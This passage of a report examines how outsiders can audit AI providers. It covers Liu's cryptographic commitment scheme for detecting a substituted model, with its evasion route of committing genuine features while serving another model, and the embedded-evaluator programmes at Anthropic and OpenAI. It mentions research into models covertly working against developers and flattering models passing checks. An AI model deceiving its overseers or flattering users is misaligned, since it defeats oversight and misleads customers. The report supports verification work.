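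Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface that is secure, flexible and comprehensive enough for rigorous audits. They also note that a blanket ban on sharing weights would be a poor rule, because a few weights would probably be harmless, while the products of weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct a model without receiving any weights. They suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

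Even with a good interface, the auditor would have to trust that the scores came from the right model. Secure hardware could help. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read, and sign a statement identifying the program that ran. The developer could load its weights, the auditor could load her probe, and only the scores would leave. The auditor would still need evidence that the loaded weights were the ones customers use.

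### Committing to internal features before a check

A cryptographic commitment is like a sealed envelope. The provider fixes a value in advance without revealing it and can't change it later without detection. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, uses commitments to a model's internal features to detect a provider that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. The scheme works as follows:

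1. The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt. At one published layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the activations for each token into features, and the provider keeps the 32 most active ones with their values.
2. For each token, the provider combines these features with the token's position, the model's name, and fingerprints of the prompt and the answer. It then applies a hash function, which turns the combination into a 32-byte fingerprint that would change if any part of it changed.
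3. The provider hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one is left. This is the root of what cryptographers call a Merkle tree. The provider sends the root to the customer along with the answer.
4. Only then does a verifier choose some tokens at random. The provider reveals their features and the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, ten fingerprints per token are enough.
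5. If the root matches, the provider hasn't changed the features since it sent the answer. The verifier compares them with a public library of 96 test prompts, which records the features that the genuine model produces.

For a test prompt i, the library lists 32 features, each with an expected value μ and a normal amount of variation σ, which comes from differences in hardware and software. If f is the value that the provider committed, the mismatch is

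zᵢ = (1/32) Σ |f − μ| / σ

and the verifier averages this over the test prompts. Suppose the library lists a feature with an expected value of 4.0 and a variation of 0.5. A committed value of 4.4 adds 0.8 to the sum, and a missing feature, which counts as 0, adds 8. On the smallest model tested, Qwen3 1.7B, the verifier rejects a session if the average exceeds 1.509. None of 112 honest runs did.

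The scheme improves on an earlier one, SVIP, by changing the order of the steps. In SVIP, the verifier asks for internal evidence after the provider has answered, so a cheating provider can serve customers a cheaper model and send only the verifier's requests to the genuine one. Liu tested 11 attacks of this kind, and the new scheme detected all of them, while an SVIP-style check detected none. The new scheme also rejected all 17 attackers in the full study, including some trained to imitate the genuine model's features. The one that came closest to passing scored 2.78 times the threshold. The commitments added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider processed 32 requests together.

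A cheating provider has one way around the scheme. It can serve the customer text from one model, run the genuine model on the same text, and commit to the genuine model's features. Liu relies on cost to discourage this. On the one system tested, cheating took 97% as long as honest service, so it would save almost nothing. That should deter a provider that wants to save money, but not one that wants to serve customers a more flattering model while passing every check. Liu suggests adding secure hardware to close the gap. A full cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the answer would also close it, but Liu puts the cost at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of running the model, which would raise the cost of an eight-cent answer to between $80 and $800.

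The scheme is also far from working on GPT-6 Astra. Liu tested it on three open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The expected values must come from someone who has run the genuine model, which for a closed model means the provider or an auditor on its premises. These values describe the model's features on 96 particular prompts, so it isn't clear how well they would match an honest model's features on a long supplier report.

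Even if all of this worked perfectly, it would show only which model ran. If the advertised model flatters users, its features will still match the library exactly, and it will pass. The 96 prompts cover topics such as grammar, facts and arithmetic, and none is designed to detect lying. Adding a "deception" feature to the library wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would first have to show that the feature is active when, and only when, the model lies.

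A commitment could still make an honesty certificate more useful. An on-site auditor could record the model's features when she certified it, and customers could later check that they were getting the same model. This would be better than comparing the model's answers from outside, provided the check could detect small updates. Liu's attackers did not include the advertised model with a little extra training in flattery, and this training might leave most of its features unchanged.

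### What providers have promised

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes the accord as voluntary and quotes its call for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could arguably meet this call by partnering with an auditor who has only API access. CNBC notes that questions about funding, access and reporting were still open.

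Providers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, including the chains of thought, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could read the raw reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers. But this access is for studying large-scale dangers, such as losing control of a model, and a buyer couldn't use it to have supplier reports checked.

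EU law has gone further for other technologies. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data.

The AI companies' own pledges go further than the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the intended access as "comparable to an employee's" and concedes that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company says that pooled or government funding would be better.

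In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work with employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged discussions or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. The last restriction could matter for honesty research, because METR might be able to run Anthropic's existing probes without knowing the architecture but would find it harder to judge whether the probes read the right part of the network.

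OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four outside organisations. The table combines the terms reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and flagged behaviour |
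| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms to be agreed, and narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its work comes closest to assessing honesty from a model's internals. ITPro reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Apollo's work is also relevant, because a model that works covertly against its developers would probably lie about it. But neither assessor's task is to measure how often a released model states something it believes is false.

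Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it "much more restrictive" than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge but considers the four organisations good choices and the investigations valuable.

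Contact with employees is a sensitive subject at OpenAI. In October it dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

Time may limit these audits as much as access does. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack in July had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. By comparison, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

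What outsiders learn will depend on the publication terms. At Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A reader may therefore learn that Apollo reached a conclusion about a model's internals and that evidence for it is missing, but be unable to judge that evidence.
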